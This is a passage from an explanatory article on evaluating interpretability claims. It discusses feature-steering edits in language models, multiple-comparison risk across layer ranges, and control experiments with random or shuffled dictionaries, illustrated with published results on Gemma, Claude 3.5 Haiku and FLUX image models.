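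The rise of "Sacramento" is much more informative than the fall of "Austin". Almost any large disturbance might make the correct answer less likely, but few would produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. This result would be surprising if the "California" label were wrong, or if the model never used a representation of the state to choose the capital.

However, the "California" features might instead directly promote words associated with California, including "Sacramento", whether or not the question is about capitals. The rise of "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities, fits this explanation. A good test would be to make the same edit on a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the model looks up whatever the question asks about the state, the answer should become "Los Angeles". If the features directly promote "Sacramento",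 it should appear here too.

The experiment also suppresses "Texas" and adds "California" at the same time. Suppressing "Texas" alone would show how much the original answer depends on it, and adding "California" alone would show how easily it overrides "Texas".

A strong edit can also change the answer when removing the features would not. The graph describes what the "Texas" features contribute at their normal activation. Suppose "Austin" leads its closest rival by 3 and the "Texas" features contribute 1 of this. Removing them leaves a lead of 2, so "Austin" is still the answer. Multiplying them by −4 subtracts 5, which puts the rival ahead by 2. The answer changes only because the edit is five times as large as the contribution in the graph. The transcoder's features also can't be negative in normal use, so a factor of −4 puts the model in a state that ordinary text might never produce.

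Ameisen and colleagues also often needed such strong edits. In the acronym example, reversing the single "say \_A" feature had little effect, and the effect became clear only at a factor of −5. They suspect they need strong edits because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, a contribution may be real even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

Finally, researchers can choose among many layer ranges and strengths. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which alone give 351 possible ranges. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing at any one setting, and someone tries 20 independent settings, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real settings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the best of many attempts is still weaker evidence than a single attempt planned in advance. Hanna and colleagues give a reason for their layer range, which helps,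 though less than reporting results for a whole grid of ranges and strengths would.

A more specific prediction is less likely to come true by luck. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph contains one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed at 9, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, so the two paths do seem to be separate, as in the graph, but this explanation of the last digit fails in the second case.

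### Repeating the check with a bad dictionary

We can find out how much a successful check means by repeating it with a dictionary that can't be right. If the bad dictionary does as well as the trained one, the check provides no evidence for the trained features.

An empty dictionary is the simplest control for comparing the effects of perturbations in two models. Suppose a perturbation moves the residual stream by 1 unit, and the next MLP responds with 0.5 units at right angles to it. The original model's total change is (1, 0.5). With an empty dictionary, the local replacement model's MLP output is a stored constant, so its change is (1, 0). The cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, although the dictionary predicts nothing about how the MLP responds. The similarity is high because the residual stream carries most perturbations forward whether or not any feature is right. A similarity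 of 0.8 would therefore be worse than this control if measured on the residual stream, but a good result if measured on MLP outputs alone.

Steering and ablation experiments need a control that also has features. Those features could have completely random weights, but a trained dictionary should beat them easily. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a harder control, in which the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values and only the encoder is trained. It also tests whether ablating matching features from different training runs has similar effects, using shuffled matches as a control, so that each feature is paired with another feature's partner. Researchers could similarly shuffle which influence belongs to which pair of features in an attribution graph and recompute the correlation.

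The following table describes what we should expect from such controls, based on how each check works:

| Check | Likely result with a bad dictionary |
|---|---|
| Output match with error terms | Passes on every prompt |
| Top token without error terms | Usually wrong, except on easy prompts |
| Effect along a direct edge | Passes, even with random features |
| Correlation between influence and effect | Probably above zero, because of direct edges |
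| Same perturbation in both models | Above zero if measured on the residual stream |
| Steering toward a chosen answer | Can pass, especially if the experimenter picks the features and strength afterwards |

The last row has some experimental support. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. Shi and colleagues cite this experiment in their survey. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features has the intended effect, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. On interpretability, the random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained ones. Successful editing on these tests is therefore almost no evidence that training found the right features. The trained features could still be meaningful, since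 a very large random dictionary may contain some useful directions by chance.

Where the control scores something but less than the trained dictionary, we can discount the part that both achieve:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{control}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{control}}$$

For example, if shuffled or random features reached a correlation of 0.50, the trained dictionary's 0.72 would give an adjusted score of $(0.72 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.44$. If the control reached only 0.05, the adjusted score would be 0.71. Both control values are invented to illustrate how much the interpretation of 0.72 depends on the control.

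Some published interventions already include a control. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied random active features instead of the planning features, the correct article did not become more likely. But setting random features to zero occasionally hurt performance. This is another reason to give more weight to an edit that produces a specific new answer than to an edit that damages the old one.

Mazur and colleagues used a stricter control, in which the rival features were sensible choices made without a graph. FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a stop sign in red even if the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. With features from the attribution graph, 82.1% of the images had the requested color. With features that tend to be active at the same time as "red", 76.7% did, and the difference was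 not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, though, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

If the only comparison had been with suppressing "red" alone, which produced the requested color in 56.2% of images, the graph would have seemed much more useful than it was. The graph's features had a clearer advantage in FLUX.1[dev], a related model. On images that had originally come out red, they succeeded in 81.9% of cases, as judged by an AI model, compared with 62.7% for features that are active together with "red".
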